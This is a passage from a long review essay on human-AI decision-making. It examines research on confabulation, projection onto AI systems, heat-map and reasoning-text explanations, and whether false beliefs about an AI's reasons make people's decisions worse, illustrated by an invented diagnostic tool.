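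Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between those that did and those that did not. Some explanations could only apply to the wrong face, such as praising a woman's dark hair after picking the blonde. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without knowing it is false. Other participants gave reasons that could only apply to their original choice, such as liking a woman's smile when the photograph in their hand showed someone solemn.

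Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but felt awkward about saying so. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) extended the method to investments and pensions in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*. They report that earlier experiments had found the effect even after allowing for attention, engagement and social pressure.

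The experiment shows that people can give a confident, detailed reason even when it cannot have been the cause. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary life, where nobody swaps the outcome. The lack of a difference between the two sets of explanations also doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting has to be argued for. People can sound equally confident giving true and false reasons, and a participant who invents a reason for choosing a face they didn't choose may still be able to give the true reason for the choice they did make.

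### How much people do know about their own decisions

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. The hidden influences may have been only part of the cause, so a person who named something else may have named a more important part. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson had also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. And they questioned people shortly after a decision, so people might do better if they watched their own thinking as it happened.

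In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe the 1977 article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but note that no programme of experiments had continued its work.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may correctly report that she compared four fabrics and chose the last, without knowing that its position led her to prefer it. On this argument, her ignorance of the position's effect does not show whether she can observe herself deciding.

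The distinction is a fair defence of introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision. The shopper leaves out what a listener would need to predict her next choice, just as the language models left out the professor's opinion.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against the sweeping version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the weights independently by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The researchers allowed for people who had simplified the problem, for instance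 by looking at only one attribute. Earlier research had assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes, but only about 40% of these participants did.

The reported weights matched the estimated ones well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes and 0.57 in an experiment on films. Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the experiments on homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without these participants and the smaller number who did the same with films, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People's reports of how they had combined the attributes were also related to the estimates, but more weakly.

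Morris and colleagues repeated the comparison with outside observers, who saw all of another person's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers were still less accurate than the person who made the choices. This suggests that people have some knowledge of their own decisions that they don't get from general theories or from watching their own behavior.

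The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. In the experiments on homes, every attribute was on the screen and was something a tenant might sensibly care about. A stocking's position was not presented as an attribute, and it was not a sensible reason to prefer that stocking. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real causes were noticeable and plausible. The newer experiments do contradict their further claim that even accurate reports never come from introspection.

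The doctor has neither advantage when she explains the tool. She can't introspect on it, and signs of a portable scanner are about as implausible a reason for diagnosing pneumonia as a stocking's position on a table is for preferring it. So the evidence that people know more about themselves than Nisbett and Wilson thought is no reason to trust her explanation of the tool more.

### Expecting the system to decide as a person would

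Plausibility doesn't fully explain which reason a person will give, because several causes may seem plausible. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that before people see any explanation, they expect the AI to make the decision they would make. In their theory, when people see a heat map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose map it resembles more. Attributing one's own way of thinking to someone or something else is called projection.

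Yang and colleagues wrote the theory as a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Here "label" means an answer the AI might give about an image:

P(label | map, image) = p(map | label, image) × P(label | image) ÷ (the same product, added up over all the labels)

P(label | image) is the person's belief about the AI's answer before she sees the map. The term p(map | label, image) measures how well the map fits with a label, and it depends on similarity:

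p(map | label, image) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity runs from 0, when the map and the person's own drawing don't overlap, to 1, when they have the same pattern. The fit falls exponentially as the two diverge. Psychologists have found the same exponential fall when people generalise from one thing to another. The number λ sets how fast the fit falls and is the only value the researchers had to estimate from people's answers.

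Suppose a picture shows a toaster with a feather lying on it, and a person has to guess whether the AI labelled it "toaster" or "quill". She sees mainly a toaster, so her initial belief in that label is 0.8. The heat map then highlights most of the feather. The numbers below are invented, and λ is set to 5.

| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before seeing the map | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Similarity between the map and her own drawing | 0.3 | 0.7 |
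| Fit: 5 × exp(−5 × (1 − similarity)) | 0.151 | 1.116 |
| Belief × fit | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| Belief after seeing the map | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Each figure in the last row is the one above it divided by the total, 0.344. The map fits "quill" about seven times better than "toaster", which is enough to overturn initial odds of four to one in favor of "toaster".

If the similarities had both been 0.5, the two fits would have been equal and her belief would have stayed at 0.8. Her belief also barely changes when the map resembles neither drawing. Suppose the heat map highlights only the portable marker in the corner of the film. She would not have drawn that corner to justify "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", so both similarities are close to zero and the formula leaves her initial belief almost unchanged. The map has shown her something important about the tool, but the formula has no term for the possibility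 that the tool is responding to something she would never consider. A real doctor might wonder about the corner, but the theory does not account for this.

### The test of the projection theory

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images and a widely used image classifier, which had labelled 30 of the images correctly and 59 wrongly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels they thought the AI had given. One label was always correct, and the other was either the wrong label the AI had given or one it often confused with the correct label. One group of 41 people saw only the images, and another of 46 also saw heat maps. Other groups drew on the images to mark the regions that mattered for each label, and the researchers averaged these drawings to calculate the similarities.

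Without heat maps, participants expected the AI to give the correct label 73% of the time, but it had done so for only about a third of the images. Their predictions were right for about 86% of the images the AI had labelled correctly and 33% of those it had labelled wrongly. With heat maps, these figures were about 83% and 47%, so the maps helped people recognise the AI's mistakes, although people still missed more than half of them. On 33 of the 89 images, the maps made people's predictions less accurate.

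The theory's predictions followed the same pattern. Yang and colleagues used the formula to calculate how often participants should predict the AI correctly on each image, then compared this with how often they did. The rank correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of rates agree on the order of the images, was 0.86.

The 0.86 rank correlation is weaker support for the whole theory than it sounds. The formula includes participants' initial beliefs, taken from the group that saw no maps, and those beliefs alone would produce some correlation because people predicted the AI far better when it was right than when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation for the initial beliefs alone, and they had not planned the 0.86 calculation before collecting their data. In a more informative analysis, which they had planned, the full formula predicted the answers of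 people who saw maps with a reliably smaller error than the initial beliefs did, so comparing the maps with people's own drawings improved the predictions.

The 73% result also has more than one possible explanation. Participants may have projected their own judgement onto the AI, or they may have believed that image classifiers are usually accurate. These are hard to tell apart because the images were easy for people, so the label participants would have given was usually the correct one. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using images that people mislabel in predictable ways. If participants expected the AI to make the same mistakes, that would be clear evidence of projection.

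The drawings also did not always measure what the theory describes. When a label was wrong, the researchers asked people to mark what they believed "the robot" had attended to, but when it was correct, they only asked people to enclose the object. Outlining a toaster is not quite the same as explaining why you would call it a toaster, though the two drawings would probably look alike for most everyday objects.

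The experiment also asked people which label the AI had chosen, but not why. A participant could correctly predict "quill" and still be wrong about which features of the feather led the AI to that label. The theory helps explain mismatches, because a person who compares every heat map with her own drawing will tend to find her own reasons in it. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether she then describes those reasons as the system's.

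### Beliefs, goals and the feeling of understanding

People who project their own judgement onto a tool may also treat it as having a point of view. Jacovi and colleagues describe how people ordinarily make sense of behaviour, using what philosophers and psychologists call folk concepts. To explain why a man robbed a bank, someone might say that he needed money, which refers to how he saw his situation. They might add that he needed it to treat an illness, a fact about the world that shaped his view. A faulty alarm helps to explain why the robbery succeeded, but it had no effect on what the man wanted or believed.

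An account of an AI system rarely supplies all these parts. For instance, a heat map marks a region of the film but doesn't show how the tool represented it. Jacovi and colleagues found at least one part missing from every explanation method they examined, and they argue that people are likely to fill in missing parts with assumptions. The doctor would naturally assume that the tool saw a shadow, took it for infection and wanted to warn her. Only the claim that it saw a shadow is about anything on the film, and in the invented case that claim is also false.

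People attribute human-like thinking even to things that don't look or talk like people. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people described simple moving shapes as if they were behaving like humans. They also cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues in which computer science students who were learning about AI attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, as people without that training did. The effect was stronger when explanations were in ordinary language, but it also appeared when the explanations didn't justify the system's decisions.

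Describing a system as having beliefs and goals can be useful. For example, saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen can be a quick and accurate way to predict its next move. But these descriptions mislead people when they create expectations that the system doesn't meet. A doctor who describes a diagnostic tool as worried about pneumonia may expect it to withdraw its warning once the shadow on the scan turns out to be a scar, as a colleague would.

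Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation successful if it leaves a person with a view of the system that further observations don't contradict. They treat faithfulness as useful for this, but not necessary. The doctor can apply this test by looking for films that conflict with her view. But a false view can pass until someone looks at the right films, as hers did before the hospital changed how it used its portable scanners.

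People are poor judges of how well they understand a decision. Cadario and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, and Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found that people overrate their understanding of human decisions relative to algorithmic ones. A patient may feel that she knows how a dermatologist judges a mole but not how an algorithm does, even though she could explain neither in detail.

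This finding complicates Yang and colleagues' proposal that people model AI systems as they model any other agent. If that were true in every respect, people should feel they understand AI systems as well as they understand other agents. People may use their own judgement to predict what an algorithm will do because they have nothing better, while remaining aware that it may work differently. That awareness could protect them from a false rationalisation, but it could fade when a system gives its reasons in fluent sentences and starts to resemble the human experts whom people wrongly feel they understand.

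### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Readers have to work out which parts of this text led to which others, although it seems to offer a full account in ordinary language, which a heat map lacks. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this.

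Researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 simple school mathematics problems. They took one sentence from a model's reasoning as the target, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again with everything else in place. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target. They ran the models at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always pick the most likely next piece of text, so that random variation could not produce the change. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

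Each of the 80 participants answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences. Only one of the marked sentences would have changed the target if removed, and the question showed how the changed target would begin. Participants had at least a bachelor's degree, spoke English as their first language, and could earn a bonus for doing well. They spent a median of 44 seconds on each question.

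On average, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither a background in science or technology nor experience with AI made a difference. Participants were right on 37.8% of the questions about DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of those about Qwen3-32B. Over so many answers, 20.9% is too low to be the result of blind guessing. Participants must have had definite ideas about what mattered in Qwen's reasoning that tended to lead them away from the answer the test counted as correct.

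Levy and colleagues also checked whether participants did better as a group. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence. This shared choice was right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text. Only 40% is possible, since 42% of 25 questions would be 10.5 correct answers.

### What deleting a sentence can reveal

The low scores don't show that people misjudge a model's reasons unless the deletion test correctly identifies those reasons. One of the questions gives reason to doubt that it does. A model had to work out the price of 16 glasses when every second glass costs 60% of the usual \$5. It reached the right total of \$64, and the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this sentence depended on the step that calculated the price of a discounted glass. The test's correct answer was the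 opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model stated the total instead of questioning it.

By the causal definition, the opening words are a reason for the target sentence, because removing them changed it. But the model had already calculated \$64 by then, and the opening words did not justify that figure. A reader who wants to know why the model gave \$64 would be right to look at the price of a discounted glass. The participants may have been answering that more natural question, even though they were asked what would happen if one sentence were missing.

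Temperature zero makes the problem worse in one respect. Suppose a model gives a 41% chance to a sentence that checks the result and a 40% chance to one that states it. If deleting a few words of filler changes these to 40% and 41%, a model at temperature zero will switch from always checking to always stating. At an ordinary temperature, it would write each sentence about as often as before. Levy and colleagues' test would count this switch the same as one caused by a drop in the chance of checking from 90% to 5%. Setting the temperature to zero removes random variation between runs, but it doesn't show how close the model was to writing something else.

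The test can also miss sentences that a model uses. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the target sentence said that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. Most participants chose the earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test counted this as wrong because the target kept its meaning when the researchers removed that sentence. But the original problem and the sentence just before the target also stated this fact. The model could have relied on the fact that participants identified and still written the same target after losing one copy of it.

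Levy and colleagues could have reduced these doubts by running each deletion many times at an ordinary temperature and measuring how much the probability of the target sentence changed. They could also have replaced filler with different filler, to see whether the model needed that particular sentence or just any sentence in its place. Checking whether each deletion changed the final answer would have helped them distinguish what caused the answer from what caused its wording. The models had solved all 15 problems, and the test did not examine whether participants understood how the models solved them.

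The experiment in its present form shows that people can't predict how small changes to a model's reasoning text will affect its next sentence. It doesn't show that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer, but it matters to anyone who reads the text to find out which step to correct. Deleting or rewriting the step that looks decisive may have no effect, and a trivial change elsewhere may alter what follows.

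The agreement among participants is harder to explain by the method. On half the questions, most of them chose the same sentence, and it was usually not the one whose removal changed the target. If the text had merely confused them, their answers should have spread across the four options. Nisbett and Wilson's observers also agreed closely with the people whose judgements they were explaining, including on the judgements that both groups explained wrongly. Readers who share the same ideas about how reasoning works tend to explain a text in the same way. If a doctor asks three colleagues why the tool flagged a film, all three may point to the shadow, and the doctor may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

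## Does the mismatch make decisions worse?

To find out whether a mismatch harms decisions, researchers would have to change what people believe about a system's reasons while keeping its recommendations the same. In the invented hospital, they could give two groups of doctors the same films with the same flags. They would tell the first group that the tool responds to shadows and the second group the truth, that it responds to signs of a portable scanner. After checking that the doctors believed what they were told, they would count the correct diagnoses. More mistakes in the first group would show that the false belief had made diagnoses worse.

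Most experiments change the explanation on the screen and then measure people's decisions. These experiments give only indirect evidence about mismatches, because a person can ignore a false explanation or misread a true one. An explanation can also affect decisions without changing anyone's view of the system's reasons, for instance if its length makes the system look competent.

### Why agreeing more can look like deciding better

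When a person can only accept or reject a recommendation, her accuracy depends on how she treats the right ones and the wrong ones:

accuracy = (share of recommendations that are right × share of those she accepts) + (share that are wrong × share of those she rejects)

Suppose an explanation leads doctors to accept 10 more of every 100 right flags from the tool and 10 more of every 100 wrong ones. The effect on their accuracy depends on how often the tool's flags are right.

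| Share of flags that are right | Gain from accepting more right flags | Loss from accepting more wrong flags | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | −4 |

The explanation does not help the doctors tell right flags from wrong ones in any of these rows, yet a study of the 90% tool would report a clear improvement. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) raise this doubt in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* about earlier experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the participants. When researchers chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good, explanations did not improve on recommendations alone. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with its help than without it.

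According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations increased people's agreement with an AI whether or not it was right. This became a common view of explanations in general, but later experiments suggest that it holds only for some explanations and some tasks.

### When people can check the answer

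Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they asked participants which of four exits a maze led to and showed them an AI's suggestion. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a line tracing a path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

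In an experiment with 340 people, the line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. There was no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide.

| Maze | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations make no difference in easy mazes, where people can find the exit without help. But the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect they found in the hardest mazes, so this conclusion is less secure than their conclusion about hard mazes.

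Their later experiments support the idea that effort matters. Participants who read the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the line, and did about as badly as those with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Overreliance was also lower, among 114 people, when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

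The researchers generated the suggestions and the lines in these experiments themselves, without a real AI, so a participant who thought that an AI had searched the maze and found its exit along that line was mistaken. This mistake did not make her decision worse, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct, no matter who drew it or why.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help people decide to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. In most of the experiments it reviews, people working with an AI and its explanations did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either would alone. The only exceptions were experiments where the explanations helped people verify the answer.

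If Fok and Weld are right, a false rationalisation should do little damage when the explanation contains a proof. But many important recommendations can't be checked the way a route through a maze can, by looking at the walls. A heat map over a shadow does not prove that the patient has pneumonia, and a list of weighted factors does not prove that a borrower will default. In these cases, people have to judge whether the supposed reason is a good one.

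### What people already know about the task

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they made such judgements. Half of them guessed from a short profile whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. The others read an online biography and guessed which of five professions the person had. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's prediction and an explanation. The AI was right on 10 of the 16, because the researchers had deliberately included more errors than the models usually made.

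For half of the cases, participants saw a LIME explanation showing which features counted for or against the prediction, as bars or coloured words. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The LIME explanations did not improve on people's unaided accuracy and led them to accept more of the AI's wrong predictions. With the similar cases, participants relied less on wrong predictions and did better than either they or the AI alone.

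The recordings help explain the difference. Participants rejected a prediction when they had a strong view of the answer, when they thought the AI had weighed the features badly, or when they knew of a limitation that made it unreliable. For example, one participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and did not need to know the AI's reasons to decide to ignore its prediction about a truck driver.

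Another participant did use the AI's apparent reasons. The biography described an adjunct clinical lecturer, and the explanation highlighted "university" but not "adjunct". The participant concluded that the AI had missed the important word and that the person was not a professor. Explanations are supposed to help in this way, by letting users compare what influenced the system with what should have influenced it. The comparison works only if the explanation is accurate and the user is right about what should matter. If the model had in fact given weight to "adjunct" and the highlighting had failed to show it, the participant would have rejected the prediction for a flaw it did not have.

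People can also invent a reason to accept the AI's explanation. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant reasoned that the person could be a medical professor, and accepted the prediction. The model chose among psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor, using only the words in the text. The participant came up with the idea of a medical professor to make sense of an explanation that might otherwise have made them doubt the prediction.

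Participants with no strong view of the answer tended to look for something wrong in the explanation and accept the prediction if they found nothing. This is risky when the explanation only shows features that the user finds reasonable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows flawed treatment advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with her own mental model, even though the AI's actual model conflicts with it.

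The similar cases may have worked better because they showed real outcomes, including some the AI had got wrong, and did not require people to judge the AI's reasons. Copying the true answers of the two similar cases would have given only 60% to 63% accuracy, so participants must have done some reasoning. But the experiment included only three wrong predictions per person for each type of explanation, or 78 in total, and nearly three quarters of the participants had used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues also note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether examples work better than weighted features. Their recordings are better evidence of how people use explanations than of which type is best.

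### Correct advice with an incorrect explanation

The experiments closest to the ideal test give people correct advice and vary whether the explanation is correct. Because the advice is the same, any difference in accuracy must come from the explanation.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Some had no AI, some had AI advice without an explanation, and others had advice with a correct or an incorrect explanation. Participants then classified buildings without the AI, which tested what they had learned. People who had received incorrect explanations performed worse both while using the AI and afterwards without it. They also gave poorer descriptions of how to tell the styles apart.

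In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanation ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations. In an example from *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues), the AI correctly identifies a cerulean warbler but incorrectly describes it as a small bird with a white belly and a grey head. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, and that people with little knowledge of birds were affected most.

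These results show that a bad explanation can lead people to reject good advice, even when they behave sensibly. Someone who reads in the AI's explanation that a bird has a grey head, and can see that it doesn't, has some reason to doubt the AI's identification. If she rejects a correct identification for this reason, she would have done better to accept it without reading the explanation.

The lasting effect that Spitzer and colleagues found has a different cause. A person who believes a false description of an architectural style will misclassify buildings as long as she remembers it. In the invented hospital, a trainee might learn what pneumonia looks like from the tool's heat maps. If the maps are wrong, she will keep making mistakes when the tool is off, even if every flag she learned from was correct.

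However, these experiments do not quite test the mismatch. The incorrect explanations contained errors about the bird or the building, and participants could learn those errors without forming any view of why the AI gave its advice. An explanation can also be wrong about the task but right about the system, as when a heat map accurately shows that the tool used the portable marker. Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct, which would show whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation describes it accurately.

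Other experiments with misleading explanations had mixed results. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) paired accurate advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced participants, which they call an "XAI halo effect". In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations with low faithfulness. Participants given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those given none, and people tended to go with their own intuition.

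These results may differ because people resist an explanation when they have their own opinion about the answer. Most people have some idea of what makes a winning song, but few can identify a warbler. This would also fit the truck driver example and the greater harm to novices in the bird experiment. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and overlapping teams ran the bird and architecture experiments, which give the clearest evidence of harm.

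### How much a correct view of the reasons helps

Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe what they thought the system was responding to, which makes it possible to compare people with right and wrong views of its reasons. They gave 200 people a task where prior knowledge would not help. Each participant saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, which had an added peak for A or an added valley for B. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the important stretch was hard to find by eye.

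A heat map highlighted part of each line. Depending on the group, it covered all of the important stretch or was shifted to one side and covered 85%, 70% or 55% of it. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap of heat map and important stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right pattern |
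|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. Within the group that had perfect heat maps, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance. Even with these faithful explanations, fewer than a third of the group could describe the pattern that the AI used.

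Everyone in that group had the same kind of heat map, so its correctness cannot explain the differences between them. Of the 14 people who correctly described the pattern the AI relied on, 12 (86%) predicted at least 80% of its answers, compared with 11 of the other 37 (30%).

This is the most direct sign in these experiments that people who are wrong about the system's reasons also perform worse, but it does not show that one causes the other. Baer and colleagues did not assign people's beliefs, and a participant who concentrated harder would probably have been better at both describing the pattern and predicting the answers. Of the 11 people who predicted well without naming the pattern, nine described something else, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern. They may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put them into words, and so acted on correct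 knowledge despite stating the wrong reason.

A correct description was also less useful when the heat map was slightly inaccurate. In the 85% group, whose map did not always show where the pattern was, only 8 of the 17 people who described the right pattern reached 80% accuracy.

The simulated AI labelled every line correctly, so a participant who correctly predicted its answer had also classified the line correctly. But participants made their predictions without seeing a recommendation. If they had seen one, they could have scored 100% by always accepting it, whether or not they understood the AI. Correctly understanding a system's reasons can improve joint decisions only when the system is sometimes wrong and the person has to work out when.

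### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a dilemma that arises when a system is wrong. A poor explanation may reveal the error, but a credible one may persuade people to accept the wrong answer. Palod and colleagues tested which of these happens with language models, using problems that participants probably couldn't solve.

They recruited high-school graduates and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four of them right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Every correct judgement earned 25 cents. The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups, which differed in what accompanied the answer:

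- nothing
- the model's full reasoning text, also called its trace
- a summary of that text by another model
- an argument that the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

Palod and colleagues report precision, which here is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Since half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers accepted:

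wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

In the group with no explanation, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so participants accepted about 53% of the wrong answers. The table compares the recalculated shares with those Palod and colleagues report directly. The differences are too small to change the conclusions.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, recalculated | Wrong answers accepted, as reported |
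|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 53% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 55% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 52% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw reasoning texts accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. That is what one would expect if the texts gave people some useful information. Participants who saw them judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides and more than the 53.8% among those who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are both "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that they make people accept more answers whether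 or not the answers are right, but the figures do not support this for the reasoning texts.

The one-sided argument fits the conclusion better, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. But acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about 4 points, and each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. If every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be about −10 to +18 points. With arguments on both sides, acceptance of wrong answers was about 7 points lower, with an interval of −21 to +7 on the same assumption. The true uncertainty is larger because each person made four of these judgements and half of the problems were the same for everyone. A study would need about 2,400 judgements of wrong answers in each group, from about 600 people instead of 25, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 58%.

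The increases in accepting right answers are larger. Under the same generous assumption, the intervals are about 2 to 28 points for the reasoning text and 1 to 27 points for the one-sided argument. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that explanations made people accept more right answers, but very little evidence about how they affected acceptance of wrong ones.

Another of the paper's claims conflicts with its own results. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and state that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increased it significantly compared with no explanation. But in their table, false trust is highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument and 41.9% for the reasoning text. They attribute the 47.3% to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer on its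 own. That is reasonable, but the groups given a reasoning text or one-sided argument still did slightly better on this measure than the group given no explanation.

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the reasoning texts, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote while producing its answers. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, even though these played no part in R1's answers. A different model wrote them afterward, with instructions to defend whatever R1 had answered.

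In Palod and colleagues' study, a false sense of why the model gave its answer was common, but it did not clearly make participants less accurate. Those who saw the one-sided argument judged 58.3% of the answers correctly, about 2 percentage points lower than those who saw the reasoning text and about 5 points higher than those who saw no explanation. The groups were too small for any of these differences to be reliable.

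A stronger pattern appears within the group that saw the reasoning texts. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the text helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7% of the time). Feeling informed may have made people less careful. However, participants rated the text after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was correct. They may also have found the texts unhelpful mainly on problems where the model was visibly having trouble, which would have made its wrong answers easier to spot.

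### When a wrong supposed reason costs accuracy

These experiments show that a bad explanation can reduce accuracy even when the advice is good. The maze experiments, however, show that some false beliefs about a system's reasons have no effect. The effect of a false belief depends on what the person does with it.

The doctor in the invented case runs the greatest risk if she treats the tool's flag as a second opinion on the shadow. Suppose that half of the patients with a faint shadow on a portable film have pneumonia, and the others have old scars. The doctor believes that the tool examines shadows and flags 80% of those caused by pneumonia and 20% of those caused by scars. If she were right, a flag would raise the chance of pneumonia from 50% to 80%. But the tool flags every portable film, so the chance is still 50% after a flag.

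Now suppose she treats a patient immediately if the chance of pneumonia is above 70%, and otherwise orders another test. Out of 100 such patients, her false belief leads her to treat all 100 without the test, and 50 of them do not have pneumonia. If hospital rules required the test for everyone, the same false belief would not affect what she did before the result came back. She would then learn more from the result than she could from the flag.

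The example may explain why the experiments' results differ. In the mazes, people could check the suggestion directly, as the doctor could with another test. The participant who knew about truck drivers' pay could rely on that knowledge instead of the AI. People who could do neither had to give more weight to the explanation, which may be why incorrect descriptions of birds harmed novices most.

Novices also gain less from understanding the system's reasons correctly. A doctor who learns that the tool responds to portable scanners can discount its flags because she knows that a scanner is not a symptom, but a patient may not know whether this matters. Correcting a mismatch should therefore most help people who can recognise a bad reason but cannot easily check the recommendation itself. Many doctors, loan officers and judges are in this position, but most of the experiments tested members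 of the public on tasks involving mazes, birds and exam problems.

A false belief can also be harmless at first and cause mistakes when conditions change, as when the invented hospital began using portable scanners for healthier patients. None of these experiments changed the cases in this way while people were still using the AI. Spitzer and colleagues came closest by taking the AI away, which left participants to rely entirely on the false rules they had learned from correct advice.

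## Does it change how much people trust the system?

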